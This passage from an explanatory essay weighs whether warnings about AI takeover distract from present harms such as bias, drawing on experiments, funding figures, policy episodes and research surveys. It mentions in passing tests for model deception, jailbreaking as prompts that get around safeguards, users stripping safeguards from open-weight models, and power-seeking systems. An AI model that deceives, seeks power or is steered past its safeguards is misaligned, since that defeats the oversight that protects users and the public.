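| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of 69 tests would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

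The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. One result from the second experiment suggests distraction: people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, though this narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The result didn't recur, and the third experiment's figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not one of 0.42.

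People read only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and gave their answers immediately afterwards. They could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

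Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction. They think the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hanna, Bender and AlgorithmWatch complain mostly about these institutional effects.

### Money and public interest

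Organisations working on present harms did not struggle for funding after the warnings of spring 2023, at least at first. They should have if money for takeover research came out of the budget for present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Hanna's institute received $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and the $500 million Humanity AI pledge followed in 2025.

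The Future of Life Institute (2018) described the two budgets as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The institute has an interest in saying so, but later figures are consistent with that description. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of AI ethics, while most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from other donors, such as Coefficient Giving.

Attention to takeover may have reduced funding for present harms even though both budgets grew, because nobody knows how much Ford would have given if its staff had never heard of AI extinction. The budgets are also unequal. Loi and colleagues complain that Coefficient Giving, under its former name, had directed $336 million to AI safety. That figure comes from 2023, and the organisation committed more than that in 2025 alone. The gap shows that the donors have different priorities, but it is evidence of distraction only if some of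 the money would otherwise have gone to present harms.

The evidence on public interest is harder to interpret. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady during 2023. After controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other subjects showed no clear effect. Critics of the extinction warnings, including Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. But GPT-4 and the warnings both came out that spring, and a popular new product can raise interest in all AI topics at once, hiding a modest shift of attention away from present harms.

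### Laws and official agendas

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that by late 2023, AI extinction had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Critics say this changed policy. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives examples. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament in September 2023. A year later, the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen immediately went on to praise the American companies' voluntary rules, and that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

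This is the distraction argument's best case because it involves a specific official, a law and a sequence of events, but the sequence doesn't establish a cause. Governments weaken regulation for other reasons, including fear of falling behind foreign competitors, and Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the extinction statement changed von der Leyen's mind about the Act. Bareis and colleagues illustrate political influence but don't measure it. They reviewed 81 journal articles on existential risk, almost none of which discussed the ownership of AI or the chips and data centres it needs. That is a serious gap in the literature, but it is little evidence of how legislators spend their time.

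Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of AI models, created an oversight board and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues use it as an example of existential risk steering policy, while Swoboda and colleagues use the governor's veto to show that existential risk had no such effect. The bill fits poorly with the theory of company influence, because anyone who prefers self-regulation is unlikely to want compulsory tests and liability. Legislators spent time on the bill, but the state still passed its laws on deepfakes.

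President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed its protections against both. The British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming more than on local air pollution. That is a fair defence of one summit, but it wouldn't justify the same priorities in a national regulator.

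*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from security threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe. The article objects that debating distant versus immediate harms can still overlook poorer countries, where misinformation was doing damage before chatbots existed.

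### Where researchers' time goes

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their vocabulary, and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Safety had therefore not displaced ethics at these conferences. Together the two fields made up only about 6% of the 102,329 papers in the initial set, so ordinary AI research takes far more talent from each field than the other could.

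The fields are also largely separate. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that a person who leaves takeover research would not necessarily move to algorithmic bias, although 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also worry that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

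Few papers in AI safety or AI ethics argue with the other field. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning that they neither argued with the other field nor combined its ideas with their own. Only 32 attacked the other field's whole approach, and most of those came from ethics. The researchers, one of whom also works at Google DeepMind, checked 272 papers themselves, but they reached good agreement with the model only after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the two fields mostly ignore each other.

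### Would fixing human failings deal with both?

If the argument from human frailty described earlier is right, reducing people's own errors and weaknesses would protect against both takeover and present harms. Researchers would then not have to choose between the two, and would have little reason to study takeover separately.

The argument fits many of the cases in this dispute. Better habits would help prevent wrongful arrests, which happen partly because police officers trust a match they should have checked. They would also help prevent errors like the misconfigured test that let Anthropic's models reach real companies.

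Swoboda and colleagues object that some dangers may not come from any one person's failing. Several research groups could each publish harmless results that become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every possible cause counts as a human failing, the advice becomes "avoid mistakes", which nobody can act on. To make the advice useful, the defender has to say which mistakes matter, and finding out may require the study of takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

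They add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and people haven't been able to tell which by adopting better habits.

### Proposals to join the two agendas

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing concerns about AI into near-term and long-term was a mistake, because work on one often helps with the other. In 2020, Jess Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, one of Swoboda's co-authors, argued that the two labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. An existing system can have uncertain and extreme effects decades from now, so a researcher who works on it doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

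Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose borrowing from corporate risk management. A chemical company's directors can plan both for a spill next month and for the day their business becomes obsolete. Sætra and Danaher would place every AI risk on a chart of likelihood against impact. In their illustration, extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is almost certain but has a lower impact. Society would then tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (through insurance, for example), or stop the activity that causes it. They want the effort to be proportionate to the risk and the responses to fit together.

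Filling in a chart makes people state their assumptions, which would improve most arguments about distraction. But the two sides disagree mostly about the likelihoods, which a chart can't supply. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics see the choice of risks to put on the chart as political. Timnit Gebru, for example, links the fixation on extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics, and she is unlikely to fill in a chart with its supporters. For such cases, Sætra and Danaher mention Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas's suggestion to cooperate only where interests overlap, such as on audits of algorithms or limits on military AI.

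The agendas can also be connected causally. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues sketch a path in which rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with a threat to everyone. This gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about biased software. But each step needs evidence, and neither paper estimates how strongly one step leads to the next.

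Loi and colleagues nevertheless think genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists multiply small probabilities by endless future generations, because present harms will always seem smaller by that measure. The earlier cost-benefit example avoids this objection by counting only people alive today. Loi and colleagues would still object to trading rights for benefits elsewhere, which no change to the calculation can resolve.

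Testing is the most practical common ground between AI ethics and AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about three-quarters of the ethics and safety papers that engage with the other field discuss what would count as adequate evidence for a claim of safety. Tests for bias and tests for deception can both fail by measuring something other than what they are meant to measure. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests in which a model must treat groups of people fairly and also withstand jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around its safeguards).

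### Choices that remain

Some safeguards work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing prejudice from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about a system that seeks power.

The sharpest conflict concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and change them. People worried about corporate power often favour this because it keeps users from depending on one company's prices or changes of strategy. People worried about misuse or loss of control point out that a developer can't recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards. More dialogue may produce compromises, such as releasing a model in stages, but a government that restricts the most capable models will still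 give a few companies more control over them.

The size of the risk matters more here than whether concern about takeover distracts from present harms. If the chance of takeover is negligible, restricting open models to prevent it isn't worthwhile, even if no other research loses funding. If the chance is several percent, losing some attention to other problems may be acceptable. A regulator with funding for ten new inspectors also has to decide how many will check hiring software and how many will examine AI companies' internal tests. Training them to judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims would let them do either job, but they would still have to divide their time between the two.
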